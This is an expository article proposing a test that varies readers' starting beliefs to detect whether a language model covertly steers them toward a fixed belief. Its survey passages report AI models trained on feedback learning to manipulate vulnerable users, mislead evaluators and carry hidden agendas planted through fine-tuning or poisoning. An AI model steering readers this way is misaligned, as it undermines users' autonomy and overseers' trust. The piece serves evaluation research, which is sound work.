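# Compensatory-response tests for whether a language model steers readers toward fixed belief states

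## What the test asks, and the ideas it needs

A compensatory-response test is a proposed way to find out whether a language model's text steers readers toward one particular belief. An experimenter asks the model the same question on behalf of readers with different starting beliefs, then checks whether its answers differ in the way needed to bring those readers to the same belief. A language model is a program, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that produces text one small piece at a time. A reader is whoever receives that text, which can be a person, a scripted program, or another model playing a person. No published study appears to have run the whole test on a language model, though researchers have measured some of its parts.

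Suppose three people ask a model whether working from home lowers a company's output, a claim on which the evidence is mixed. In their questions, the doubter gives the claim a probability of 0.2, the undecided reader 0.5 and the believer 0.8. These are their starting beliefs. Each then reads the model's explanation and gives a probability again, which is the endpoint.

One possibility is a constant push, meaning a slant that doesn't depend on who is reading. All three readers get much the same text, such as one that leads with the studies supporting the claim and covers the other studies late. All three finish more convinced than they began, and their order from least to most convinced stays the same.

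Under accommodation, the model shifts its text toward what the reader already thinks. The doubter reads mostly about firms where output held up, the believer reads mostly about firms where it fell, and the undecided reader gets a balanced summary. The doubter and the believer probably end up further apart in their views than they started. Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, is the familiar example.

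A model compensates when it adjusts its text to each reader's starting belief so that different readers end up near the same belief. If the target is a belief of 0.7 in some claim, a doubter gets a strong case for the claim and an undecided reader gets a milder one. A believer who is already above 0.7 gets a text that emphasizes small samples and badly matched comparison groups, which lowers their belief slightly. All three readers end up near 0.7.

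The believer's text is the more informative one, because neither a bias toward the claim nor a habit of agreeing would produce it. But someone who read only that text would see sensible caution. Agendas can be hard to detect in single replies even when they are overt. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, studied hidden intentions, their term for covert agendas in a model's outputs that can steer what users believe or do. They created replies in which the agenda was deliberately overt and trained classifiers to detect it. For several kinds of agenda, the classifiers' F1 score (which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms) fell below 0.15 when the agenda appeared in an unfamiliar context. Comparing the replies that different readers get uses information that no single reply contains, but it is not yet known whether this would catch more agendas.

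### How a model learns to write

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they feed it an enormous collection of existing text and have it assign a probability to each next token, a word or fragment of a word. They then adjust the model's internal numbers so that the token which actually came next gets a higher probability. For a token $x_t$, the quantity they push up is

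$$\log p(x_t \mid x_0, \ldots, x_{t-1}),$$

the log of the probability that the model gave to that token, given everything before it. Nothing in this expression stands for a reader. The document already exists, and nobody's opinion about working from home changes when the model guesses its next word well or badly.

Pre-training does seem to teach a model a lot about what people believe, though. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave a story to a model that had only been pre-trained. In the story, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants the same job. The model continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference. They argue that the model has to represent what each character knows and wants to continue the story sensibly. So pre-training may give a model the ability to track a reader's beliefs, which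 compensation requires, without giving it any preference about what those beliefs should be.

The second stage is post-training. CSET's *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs* explains that developers train models further because pre-trained models can be awkward to use and can produce harmful text. They may show the model examples of good replies or use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people pick the better of two replies, and developers train a second model to predict those choices. They then train the original model so that it is more likely to give replies the second model scores highly. Anthropic, for example, reports that it post-trained Claude Opus 5 toward a written statement of values and that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection" among other tasks.

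Here the reward depends on a reader's judgement of the reply. Ordinarily, this rater does not state a probability for some claim before and after reading, and the reward does not rise because the rater has reached a particular probability, such as 0.7.

That is a reason to doubt that training routinely produces fixed targets for belief, but it doesn't prove that training never does. There is good evidence that rewards can teach a model to influence its readers. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) says that models could learn manipulation by imitating manipulative text from the internet or through RLHF. Later experiments support the concern about rewards. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training on an imperfect measure of human approval produced a model that persuaded evaluators even when it was wrong. When the researchers rewarded only correct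 answers, correctness rose but approval barely rose, or even fell. On question answering, this was partly because the explanations were unconvincing and left evaluators unsure.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. So training on a reward can make a model adapt its text to the reader in ways that increase the reward.

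However, these rewards favour responses that users approve of. If users approve of agreement, the model will probably learn accommodation, the reverse of compensation. A fixed target for belief would need a more specific source. A reward might happen to depend on a particular belief, or someone might plant the target on purpose. Srivastav and colleagues list covert fine-tuning and training-data poisoning among the ways a hidden agenda can get into a model.

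### Words that fit and words that have an effect

The text for the believer contains the sentence "however, the samples were small". It may be there because research summaries usually include such a sentence at about that point, or because it will lower this reader's confidence, and the wording would be the same either way.

*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) similarly distinguishes predicting what text comes next from predicting what will happen after an action. Ordinary pre-training directly teaches only the first. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) suggests that predicting sufficiently varied text may also implicitly teach a model about actions and their consequences, which seems plausible because much writing records someone making an argument and someone else responding. But a model could know what a sentence would do to a reader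 without producing the sentence for that reason. To produce it for that reason, the model would have to meet something like the rough definition of agency that Marks and colleagues give: it has preferences about future states, reasons about the consequences of its actions, and behaves in ways that bring about the states it prefers. Here, the future state is a reader's degree of belief.

The line can blur. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers a model that predicts the future for people who will read the prediction and act on it. If the model takes its own influence into account, it may settle on a forecast that comes true partly because people read it. Its text then depends on its effects even though its only job is prediction. (The argument does not assume that models in general try to maximise their accuracy.)

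An experimenter can partly distinguish the two explanations by changing the reader and keeping the task the same. If the model is only matching the genre, a reader's stated belief should affect the text only as much as it does in other writing of that genre. But good human writers routinely adapt to their audiences, and pre-training data contain a lot of their work, so a model that imitated a skilled persuader would also compensate for the reader's starting belief. The test can therefore detect text that is adjusted as if toward a target belief, but it can't show what inside the model causes the adjustment.

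### Belief as a number

The test treats belief as a matter of degree, which is the central idea of Bayesian epistemology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the field as the study of how strongly people ought to believe things and how evidence ought to change that. A degree of belief is a probability $p$ between 0 and 1. The corresponding odds are $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1.

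Bayes' rule gives the change that a piece of evidence should make. It takes a simple form in odds, which the University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule* states for any two hypotheses. For a claim and its negation it reads

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{prior odds}.$$

Prior odds are the odds before the evidence arrives and posterior odds those after. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

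$$\log(\text{posterior odds}) = \log(\text{likelihood ratio}) + \log(\text{prior odds}).$$

With natural logarithms, the doubter's 0.2 becomes $\ln(0.2/0.8) \approx -1.39$, the undecided reader's 0.5 becomes 0, and the believer's 0.8 becomes $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx +1.39$. Evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false adds 1.39, which moves a reader from 0.2 to 0.5, or from 0.5 to 0.8.

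Log-odds measure changes in belief better than probabilities do, because equal evidence shifts log-odds by the same amount wherever the reader starts. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains that each piece of evidence with a ratio of 2 to 1 doubles the odds and so adds the same amount of credibility, however much is there already. In probabilities, that evidence takes an undecided reader from 0.5 to about 0.67, but takes someone at 0.98 only to about 0.99. An experimenter who compared raw probabilities might conclude that the text had pushed the reader at 0.98 less, when it had pushed both equally hard.

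The push of a text is how far, and in which direction, it moves a standard reader in log-odds. The test uses a standard reader because real readers don't strictly follow Bayes' rule, and the same text may move two people by different amounts. Starting beliefs mattered a great deal in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), where one model tried to persuade another. The theory behind that work predicts that a persuader gains most when the starting belief is middling, because a small shift can then change a decision. So if the doubter moves further than the believer, the cause may be the readers or the text, and the test has to measure the text separately to find out.

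### What a fixed belief state is

A fixed belief state is a specific degree of belief in a stated claim, such as 0.7, that does not depend on who is reading. The target state is the fixed belief state that an experimenter suspects a model's text is steering readers toward.

Steering readers toward a fixed belief state is narrower than pushing them in one direction. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) had a model play a prosecutor and choose and frame evidence to maximise the probability of conviction. That instruction has a direction but no stopping point. The prosecutor has reason to push even a judge who is already 95% sure of guilt, and never has reason to raise doubt. A model with a target of 0.7 does have reason to raise doubt whenever a reader starts higher. This difference fades as the target approaches certainty. If the target were 0.99, readers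 at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would all get text in favour of the claim. Only the strength of the text could then reveal the target, since readers with more doubt would need a bigger push. For a clear result, the starting beliefs should fall on both sides of the suspected target.

It is harder to separate a fixed target from a concern that readers be right. Developers tell their models to care about accuracy. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, ask Claude to avoid creating false impressions, including by selective emphasis, and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* lists "avoiding steering users with an agenda" among its aims. A model that lived up to these documents would not bring the three readers together if it simply gave them all the same evidence, because by Bayes' rule the same likelihood ratio leaves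 the gaps between their log-odds unchanged. But if the doubter had never heard of one important study and the believer had misread another, a good teacher would tell them different things, and they would end up closer together even though the teacher had no agenda.

The difference between explaining evidence honestly and steering readers toward a fixed belief shows when the evidence changes. If a large new study strongly supports the claim, an honest explanation should leave readers more confident in the claim than before. If their confidence still ends at 0.7, as before, and the text now plays down the study, the model appears to be steering them toward that level.

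### The test in three steps

1. Vary the starting belief. Give the model readers who differ in how probable they find the claim and, as nearly as possible, in nothing else.
2. Look for offsetting changes in the text. Readers below the suspected target should get text that pushes up, and harder the further below they are. Readers above it should get text that pushes down.
3. Look for a common endpoint. Measure belief in the same claim after reading, and check whether the readers have come together near the target.

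Cyberneticists use the term equifinality for reaching the same end from different starting points. A common endpoint is weak evidence of steering by itself, because a single overwhelming proof would bring almost anyone close to certainty even if the text never changed. Changes in the text are also weak evidence alone, since accommodation to the reader produces many of them. Good evidence of steering needs both convergence and changes in the text that account for it.

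*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applies the same vary-and-watch logic to a different suspected aim. Its premise is that a reward-seeking model should behave differently once it believes that its grader rewards something different. Changing that belief alone is not enough to identify reward-seeking. If a model comes to believe that the grader likes a certain style of code and begins to write it, the model may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that the user likes that style too. The researchers therefore make the grader's and the user's preferences conflict, so that the two explanations predict different code. In the three-reader case, the text written for the believer distinguishes compensation from the other two explanations. Accommodation and a constant push in favour of the claim both predict a text that supports it, while compensation toward 0.7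 predicts one that raises doubts.

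## Equifinality and the test for a controlled variable

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James described a way to detect a fixed end pursued by varying means. He compared Romeo moving toward Juliet with iron filings moving toward a magnet. Both move in a straight line, so someone who only watched them arrive would see no difference. James suggested putting something in the way. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against it forever, but if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds a way around.

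James made the same point with air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles rising through water lodge under an inverted jar, but a frog trapped there swims back down and escapes under the rim. He thought that choosing means to pursue an end was the mark of mind, though some of his own cases make that look doubtful. A headless frog wipes acid off its right knee with its right foot, and if an experimenter has amputated that foot, the frog often uses the left one. Later writers mostly kept James's use of an obstacle but dropped his claim about minds.

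In the 1890s the German biologist Hans Driesch found something similar in embryos. Fragments of a sea urchin embryo grew into whole animals, and two fragments joined together grew into a single one. According to Information Philosopher, this refuted preformation, the theory that the first cell already contains the animal's entire future development. If the theory were right, half an embryo should have produced half an animal. Driesch came to believe that natural science could not explain life, a position called vitalism.

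The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, whose *General System Theory* appeared in 1968, sought to explain equifinality by the difference between closed and open systems. An open system exchanges matter or energy with its surroundings. According to the UIA's encyclopedia entry *Equifinality*, the initial state of a closed system determines its final state, as in chemical equilibrium, so only an open system can be equifinal.

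Equifinality doesn't require much. If a bath has its tap running and its plug out, the water drains faster the deeper it gets, so the level settles at the same height whether the bath started nearly empty or nearly full. Nothing in the bath measures the level. If someone covers half the drain, the water settles at a higher level and stays there. A toilet cistern also fills to the same height from any starting level, but it has a float that opens a valve when the water drops. If the cistern springs a small leak, the valve lets in more water and the level hardly changes. Both are equifinal, but only the cistern compensates. (Von Bertalanffy argued that equifinality set organisms apart from physical devices, according to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Equifinality*, which adds that computer models have since blurred the distinction. The bath blurs it too.)

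Readers with different starting beliefs may end up with the same belief even if the model is not steering them toward it. Similarly, a bath with the tap running and the drain open can settle at the same water level whether it starts full or empty, although nothing is regulating the level. To test for steering, an experimenter has to introduce something that would shift the readers' final beliefs and check whether the model changes its output to counteract it.

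### Feedback, plasticity and persistence

The cistern works by negative feedback. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) made negative feedback the basis of a scientific account of purpose. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to wartime work on a device meant to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purpose in terms of systems that reduce the gap between how things are and a goal.

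In negative feedback, the size of the remaining error controls what the system does next. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful in this sense, but a clock isn't, because its orderly movement doesn't head toward a final condition. Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, objects that heading toward a goal isn't enough to show purpose, since the iron filings do that too. In his view, James's obstacle distinguishes purposeful behavior from the filings' movement.

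Rosenblueth and colleagues also described purposeful behaviour that gets no feedback while it is under way. A snake may strike at a frog so fast that nothing it sees during the strike can alter the movement. Similarly, a language model writing a single reply can use what the reader said beforehand, but it gets no information about the effect of its text until the reader answers. It could still compensate for the reader's starting belief, but only as well as it can predict how far a given text will change that belief. In a longer conversation, the reader's answers provide feedback that the model can use to correct its errors.

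Over the following decades several writers, including Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, tried to define goal-directedness without mentioning goals, intentions or minds. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, reviews these attempts. Their core is a pair of conditions on how a system behaves with respect to some outcome:

- **Plasticity.** The system achieves the outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths.
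- **Persistence.** If disturbances within a certain range occur, inside or outside the system, it makes compensating changes that keep it on a path to the outcome.

A disturbance, in this definition, is anything that would prevent the outcome if the system made no compensating change. Tugby's example is a falcon. The falcon reaches nearby prey from wherever in a field it starts, so its behaviour is plastic with respect to catching prey. If the prey moves or an obstacle gets in the way, the falcon adjusts its flight, so its behaviour is also persistent. The definitions also cover systems that maintain a state. The human body stays at about 37°C in different climates (plasticity) and responds to a sudden drop in outside temperature (persistence).

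Giving a model readers with different starting beliefs mainly tests plasticity. A different starting belief is also a disturbance, since it would change the endpoint if the text stayed the same, but a more direct test of persistence would interfere partway through the conversation. Suppose a model has been arguing to the doubter that working from home lowers output. The doubter then reports that a friend has just explained the evidence and that they now give the claim a probability of 0.9. If the model's target state is 0.7, its next message should raise doubts about the claim it has been defending.

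### Powers's test, step by step

Plasticity and persistence describe what to look for once someone has named the outcome. William Powers, the founder of perceptual control theory in psychology, worked on how to identify the outcome. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, argued that earlier cyberneticists had concentrated on the wrong end of the system, because a control system controls what it senses and varies its output as much as it has to. A driver, for example, keeps the view of the road roughly constant by turning the wheel as the wind changes. Powers used the term reference signal for the internal setting that the sensed input has to match, and he regarded an organism's reference signals as its purposes. An observer cannot read these signals directly and has to infer them from the states the organism preserves.

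His method for doing so is the test for the controlled variable. Marken (2009), in *You Say You Had a Revolution*, illustrates it with a beaver. Someone might guess that a beaver builds its dam to get rid of the noise of running water. The experimenter then plays amplified water noise through a loudspeaker nearby. If the noise at the beaver's position goes up and stays up, the guess was wrong. If the beaver piles material around the loudspeaker until it can no longer hear the noise, the guess survives, and the experimenter tries another disturbance. (As of 2009 nobody had systematically run this test on dam building.)

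A simpler case is the cursor-tracking task in Marken's web demonstration *Nature of Control* (2014). A person tries to keep a cursor under a target line by moving a mouse, while a computer keeps pushing the cursor sideways by an amount that the person can't see. Written out in full, the test then goes like this:

1. Guess the variable. Here the guess is the distance between the cursor and the target.
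2. Disturb it. The computer's pushes do this.
3. Predict the effect if nothing opposes the disturbance. If the mouse stayed still, the cursor would wander exactly as far as the computer pushed it.
4. Compare the prediction with what happens. Marken divides the expected variation by the observed variation and calls the result stability. A stability of 1 means no control, and a much larger value means good control.
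5. Find the action that opposes the disturbance. Here it is the mouse movement, which mirrors the disturbance with a correlation that is usually stronger than −0.99.
6. Check that the system senses the variable. If the experimenter hides the cursor, control should disappear.

It helps to see why the mirror image in step 5 appears. Marken describes a control system with two equations, which in slightly simplified form are

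$$o = G(r - p), \qquad p = F o + d.$$

The sensed value of the controlled variable is $p$, the reference value is $r$, the system's output is $o$ and the disturbance is $d$. $G$ is how strongly the system reacts to an error, and $F$ is how far one unit of output moves the variable. Both equations hold at once, because output affects input while input affects output. Solving them together gives

$$p = \frac{FG\,r + d}{1 + FG}, \qquad o = \frac{G(r - d)}{1 + FG}.$$

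When $FG$ is large, $p$ is close to $r$ and $o$ is close to $(r - d)/F$, so the variable stays near its reference value and the output cancels the disturbance. If $r = 0$, $F = 1$ and $G = 9$, a disturbance that would have moved the cursor 100 pixels moves it only 10, because the mouse moves it 90 pixels the other way.

*Nature of Control* reports that the correlation between cursor and mouse movements is usually between −0.2 and 0.2, even though the cursor is the only thing that tells the person how to move. This is surprising if one thinks of behaviour as a response to a stimulus. Marken had people do the task twice with the same hidden disturbance. Their mouse movements on the two trials were nearly identical, but the cursor movements that supposedly caused them were not highly correlated. When control is good, the controlled variable barely moves, so it reveals little about what the system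 is doing. If a model steered its readers very well, their final beliefs would likewise be nearly the same and not very informative on their own. The relationship between their starting beliefs and the text would be more informative.

The person in the tracking task can also decide to keep the cursor about an inch to the right of the target. The average distance from the target is then large, which looks like poor control, but stability is still high because the cursor varies far less than it would have if nobody had touched the mouse. An experimenter who suspects a target state can therefore use stability to test for one without knowing what it is. Whether the initial guess was 0.5 or 0.7 matters little, because the experimenter first checks whether endpoints vary much less than they would have if every reader had received the same text, and then looks at where they gather.

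The factor $F$ can mislead an experimenter. Output is roughly $(r - d)/F$, so halving $F$ doubles the output needed to cancel the same error, even though the system itself hasn't changed. Marken gives the example of a cyclist who has to brake differently on a wet road and so appears to have become more responsive, although only the road has changed. For a model with a belief target, $F$ would be something like how easily a reader changes their mind. Stubborn readers would get more one-sided text than open-minded readers with the same starting belief, even if the model had no stronger tendency to steer them.

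Step 6 must be adapted, because a model has no access to a reader's belief, only to words that indicate it. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) point out that living things also generally respond to markers of a condition and not to the condition itself. Blood platelets, for example, detect injuries by responding to a short repeated sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein they normally meet only when a blood vessel is damaged. Hill and colleagues argue that biological systems make mistakes because a marker can be present when the condition is absent. An experimenter can likewise separate the marker from the belief. If the doubter's question gives no sign of doubt, compensation should disappear. If a doubter claims to be a believer, the text should follow the claim, and the endpoint should then miss the target in a predictable direction.

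### Picking the wrong variable

A system can pass steps 1 to 5 and still be controlling something other than what the experimenter guessed. Marken gives an example in a footnote. Putting a heater next to a thermostat makes the furnace produce less heat, as expected if the device controls temperature, but a device that controls humidity could show the same relationship. The opposing action shows that the system is controlling something, but the experimenter has to apply further disturbances to find out what.

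Marken's *Just Following Instructions* (2017) demonstrates the problem with an interactive task. A coloured disk appears on the screen surrounded by six grey ones. The computer keeps changing the coloured disk's size, and the participant has to move the mouse to hold it at about a quarter of an inch across. In the first phase the grey disks stay the same size, and people do well. In the second phase the grey disks grow and shrink. In Marken's sample results, control was nearly three times more accurate in the first phase than in the second. The errors also followed a pattern, with the coloured disk growing and shrinking along with the grey ones.

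Marken's explanation is that participants had all along been controlling the disk's size relative to the disks around it, not its actual size. As long as the surrounding disks stayed constant, the two quantities were indistinguishable. An instructor who assumed that people control what they are told to control would conclude that their performance had collapsed, even though they were still controlling relative size almost perfectly.

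A tester of language models could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a model acts like a good teacher and fills in whichever side of the argument a reader has missed. It would seem to be compensating toward a middling belief, but the controlled variable would be the reader's familiarity with both sides. To separate the two, the experimenter needs a disturbance that affects one variable and not the other. For instance, a believer could list the main counterarguments in their question and still give the claim a probability of 0.8. A model that controls the reader's belief would still have to lower that probability, while a model that controls familiarity would have little to add.

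No finite series of disturbances rules out every alternative. Marken says only that the experimenter can "tentatively conclude" that a variable is under control once every disturbance that should have affected it has failed to do so.

### The marble in the bowl

A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, even if someone nudges it on the way. By the definitions above, its behaviour seems both plastic and persistent, but most people don't think marbles have goals.

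The marble fits some modern definitions too. Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve toward a target configuration set from any state in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations, which are changes made to the system along the way. One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it may finish earlier or later but arrives at the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such a change. A satellite is not an optimising system with respect to its orbit, because it has no tendency to return to its old orbit after a small push.

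For readers, the target set would be beliefs close to 0.7, and the basin would be all the starting beliefs from which the model's text leads there. Flint notes that every basin has an edge. A reader who is practically certain, or who distrusts anything a chatbot writes, might be outside it. If that reader's belief didn't converge, the model could still have a target for everyone else.

Flint accepts that a ball in a valley is an optimising system, but a weak one. It recovers if someone changes its position or velocity, but a barrier across the slope will stop it. Adding a robot designed to get the ball to the bottom lets the system cope with the barrier too. The difference between the marble and the falcon is therefore one of degree, measured by how many kinds of perturbation each can absorb. Systems also differ in how easily their target can change. A tiny change to the robot's memory would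 make it deliver the ball somewhere else, but no tiny change to a ball rolling downhill would redirect it in this way. *Defining optimization* calls cases like the marble boring optimisation, on the grounds that people care about optimisation because it is in some way unusual or impressive.

To exclude the marble altogether, Nagel followed Sommerhoff in adding a third requirement, orthogonality, which Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls "somewhat obscure". It is meant to rule out behaviour that simply follows from a physical law. It is usually interpreted as requiring that whatever does the correcting can vary independently of the disturbance. When the marble is displaced by a given distance, gravity and the shape of the bowl determine the force that pulls it back. A furnace, by contrast, can be on or off at any room temperature, and a thermostat is needed to make its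 state depend on the temperature.

Readers can also converge on a belief without the model steering them towards it. Suppose they all read the same article, which ends by reporting that most economists give the claim a probability of about 0.7, and they all adopt roughly that figure. Flint's definition treats the model and its readers as one system, so it would count this convergence as optimisation and would not distinguish it from steering.

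Nagel's condition distinguishes them, because an experimenter can vary the text and the reader separately. In the swap test, the experimenter gives the believer the text that the model wrote for the doubter. If the believer still ends up near 0.7, the convergence comes from how readers react to that text. If the believer rises to 0.95, the earlier convergence depended on matching the text to the reader.

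### Missed, hidden and imitated goals

The marble reaches an end without having a goal, but other objections concern systems that have a goal and don't reach it. Tugby calls this the problem of failure. If experimenters attribute goals only after watching a system succeed by various routes, they have no basis for attributing one to a system that rarely or never succeeds. Rosenblueth and colleagues had already described such a system, a machine that follows a moving light but overcorrects, swings further and further to either side, and misses. They compared it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum who tries to drink a glass of water and spills it.

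A model could fail in the same way. If it steered readers toward 0.7 but overestimated how stubborn they are, it might move the doubter up to 0.9 and the believer down to 0.5. The doubter would then end up more convinced than the believer, and an experimenter who looked only for convergence would miss clear compensation in the text.

The obvious reply is to define a system's goals by what it would do in other circumstances, whether or not it succeeds in the actual ones. The overcorrecting model would have brought its readers to 0.7 if they had been as stubborn as it predicted. This definition suits language models rather well because experimenters can test many of these hypothetical cases. They can give the same model the same question many times and change only the reader, whereas they can't replay an animal's situation with only one thing changed.

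The hypothetical test works less well against the problem of multiple goals, which Tugby takes from the philosopher Israel Scheffler. In his example, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. To show that the cat is after a mouse rather than a bird, one can say that it would have caught a mouse if one had appeared. But it would also have gone for a bowl of cream, and it wasn't crouching there for cream. The test therefore attributes too many goals to the cat. Similarly, a text that raises the doubter's belief is consistent with a target of 0.7, a target of 0.95 or an aim of persuading people as much as possible. Testing the believer as well rules out some of these goals. But the model could still be steering a related belief, such as whether companies should keep their offices, and changing belief in the stated claim only as a side effect.

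A test can also destroy the goal it is meant to detect. Suppose a cat is hunting for a mouse, but whenever one appeared, its owner would offer it salmon and it would lose interest in the mouse. The cat is hunting now, even though it wouldn't catch a mouse if one appeared. Philosophers call this kind of interference a fink, after C. B. Martin's example of a device that cuts the power to a live wire the instant anything touches it. The equivalent for a language model would be a prompt so obviously experimental ("my probability for this claim is 0.2") that the model detects the test and stops steering. David Lewis dealt with finks by considering only cases in which the system keeps the internal properties that produce the behaviour. An experimenter can keep a model's weights the same, but the model may still stop steering because its behaviour also depends on the prompt. It is probably better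 to phrase the reader's belief as a real user would.

Lewis's remedy doesn't help when the interference comes from outside. Boron rods prevent a chain reaction in a pile of uranium without changing the uranium, and Tugby describes a bird of prey that misses because its prey casts confusing shadows. An instruction to give every user the same balanced summary could hide a belief target in this way. The experimenter would find no compensation, even though the model would compensate without the instruction.

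Mimicry is the reverse. In an example of Lewis's, a styrofoam dish makes an annoying noise when struck, and a bystander who hates the noise tears the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. The readers who all adopt the economists' figure are a similar case, because they produce the effect that seems to come from the text. The swap test should expose this. Douglas Ehring's bird of prey is a harder case. It tries to kill but systematically only wounds, so wounding seems to be its goal. Similarly, a model that aimed at 0.9 but wrote weakly persuasive text might regularly leave doubters at 0.7. Testing the believer at 0.8 would distinguish this from a target of 0.7, because a model aiming at 0.9 would push that reader up.

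Defenders of the hypothetical approach have tried to handle all such cases at once by adding that the system would reach its goal if there were no obstacles. Tugby objects that nobody can list every possible obstacle, and that defining an obstacle as anything that prevents the outcome makes the claim empty. It would then mean only that the outcome would occur unless something stopped it, which is true of everything. He doesn't claim to have ruled out a better formulation, but he suggests that goal-directedness may be a real property of some systems, and that facts about what they would do are symptoms of it.

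Okasha criticises Nagel for confusing what makes a process goal-directed with how people can tell that it is. Plasticity and persistence can be good evidence of goal-directedness even if they fail as a definition, so an experimenter can still use them. But the charge of emptiness applies to experiments too. If the endpoints fail to converge and the experimenter is free to blame stubborn readers, confusing questions or an unlucky choice of claim, no result could count against the hypothesis. An experimenter can avoid this by writing down beforehand which starting beliefs and disturbances the model should be able to handle, and in what share of cases it has to do so.

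## Earlier tests of whether signals are aimed at what a receiver knows

In *Do it yourself*, Runkel (2003) describes a two-person game based on Powers's test for the controlled variable. One player lays four coins on a table in some pattern, such as three in a cluster and one apart, and writes down the pattern. The tester has to discover the pattern by pushing coins, without discussing it. If a push spoils the pattern, the first player moves a coin to restore it. Otherwise they say "no error". The tester continues until they are sure of three moves that will bring a correction and three that won't.

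The three moves without a correction matter as much as the other three. Runkel warns that testers often feel sure of a geometric pattern when the other player was keeping the coins in order of date or size. If the coins lie in a straight line in order of date, a tester who thinks the line is the pattern will push a coin out of line and be surprised to hear "no error". An experimenter testing a language model should likewise predict which changes the model will not correct for. If the model is steering belief in the claim about working from home, changing the reader's profession but not their belief should leave the text's push about the same.

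The game is easier than the real task because the player has agreed to correct every error and to say when there isn't one. A language model isn't bound by these rules, and its replies can vary between runs even when the reader stays the same.

Robertson et al. (1999), in *Testing the self as a control system*, applied the method to conversation. They treated a person's self-image as the controlled variable, disturbed it with statements that contradicted it, and recorded people's spoken corrections. Both the disturbance and the compensation were therefore words, as they would be with a language model. The main difficulty is that people correct false statements about many things, so a correction may only show that they care about accuracy. Another possible explanation is that people just dislike criticism. Excessive compliments would help to rule this out, because someone who is keeping their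 self-image at a fixed level should reject those too.

### Chimpanzees and the snake

In the coin game and the self-image experiment, the controlled variable belongs to the person making the corrections. Studies of animal alarm calls are closer to the case of a model and its readers, because they test whether a signal depends on what the receiver knows.

In *Wild Chimpanzees Inform Ignorant Group Members of Danger* (2012), Catherine Crockford and colleagues showed wild chimpanzees in Uganda a model snake. The chimpanzees were more likely to give an alarm call if the group members with them were unaware of the snake. USA Today's *Chimps warn their unaware friends of dangers* reports that the researchers monitored 33 animals over two years of experiments.

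The obvious objection is that a chimpanzee that doesn't know about a snake also behaves differently from one that does. It may keep walking toward the snake, for example, so a caller could follow the rule "call when someone walks toward a snake" without keeping track of what anyone knows.

Crockford, Wittig and Zuberbühler (2017), in *Vocalizing in chimpanzees is influenced by social-cognitive processes*, tried to separate these explanations. They first reanalysed 37 trials with 22 chimpanzees from the earlier experiment, looking for a behaviour they called marking. A chimpanzee marks a snake by moving to where it can see both the snake and another chimpanzee, then looking back and forth between them. Marking happened in 14 trials and was more likely if the others had not seen the snake, and also if a close companion was there.

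In all 14 trials, the chimpanzee stopped marking only after the others had seen the snake. It stopped as they left the snake, when their risk fell, in only two trials. The timing matters because researchers can easily confuse knowledge with safety. *Chimpanzee Alarm Call Production Meets Key Criteria for Intentionality* counted group members as safe if they were aware of the snake, up a tree or more than 10 metres away. A chimpanzee that stops calling once everyone is safe in this sense may be responding to what they know or only to where they are.

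The reanalysis also covered how the signals affected receivers. When the first chimpanzee gave no signal, others passed within a metre of the snake in 6 of 15 trials, apparently without noticing it. None did so in the 22 trials with a signal.

In the 2017 paper's second experiment, no receiver was present. As a chimpanzee walked along a path, a hidden loudspeaker played another group member's call, either a "rest hoo", which has nothing to do with snakes, or an "alert hoo", which chimpanzees give to threats. An average of about 26 seconds later, the chimpanzee came across a model snake. The call was its only clue to what the absent chimpanzee knew. Ten chimpanzees took part in 21 trials. After the rest hoo, they called more, were more likely to mark the snake, and kept checking the direction of the loudspeaker. They quickly lost interest in that direction after the alert hoo.

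Arousal is a rival explanation, since an alert hoo might have prepared the listener for a threat and so made the snake less startling. In *Wild chimpanzees inform ignorant group members of danger*, arousal and risk did not significantly explain whether chimpanzees called, but they did affect how fast they called. If arousal explained the results of the playback experiment, the chimpanzees should have called faster after the rest hoo. They called more slowly, perhaps because they were pausing to listen for a reply.

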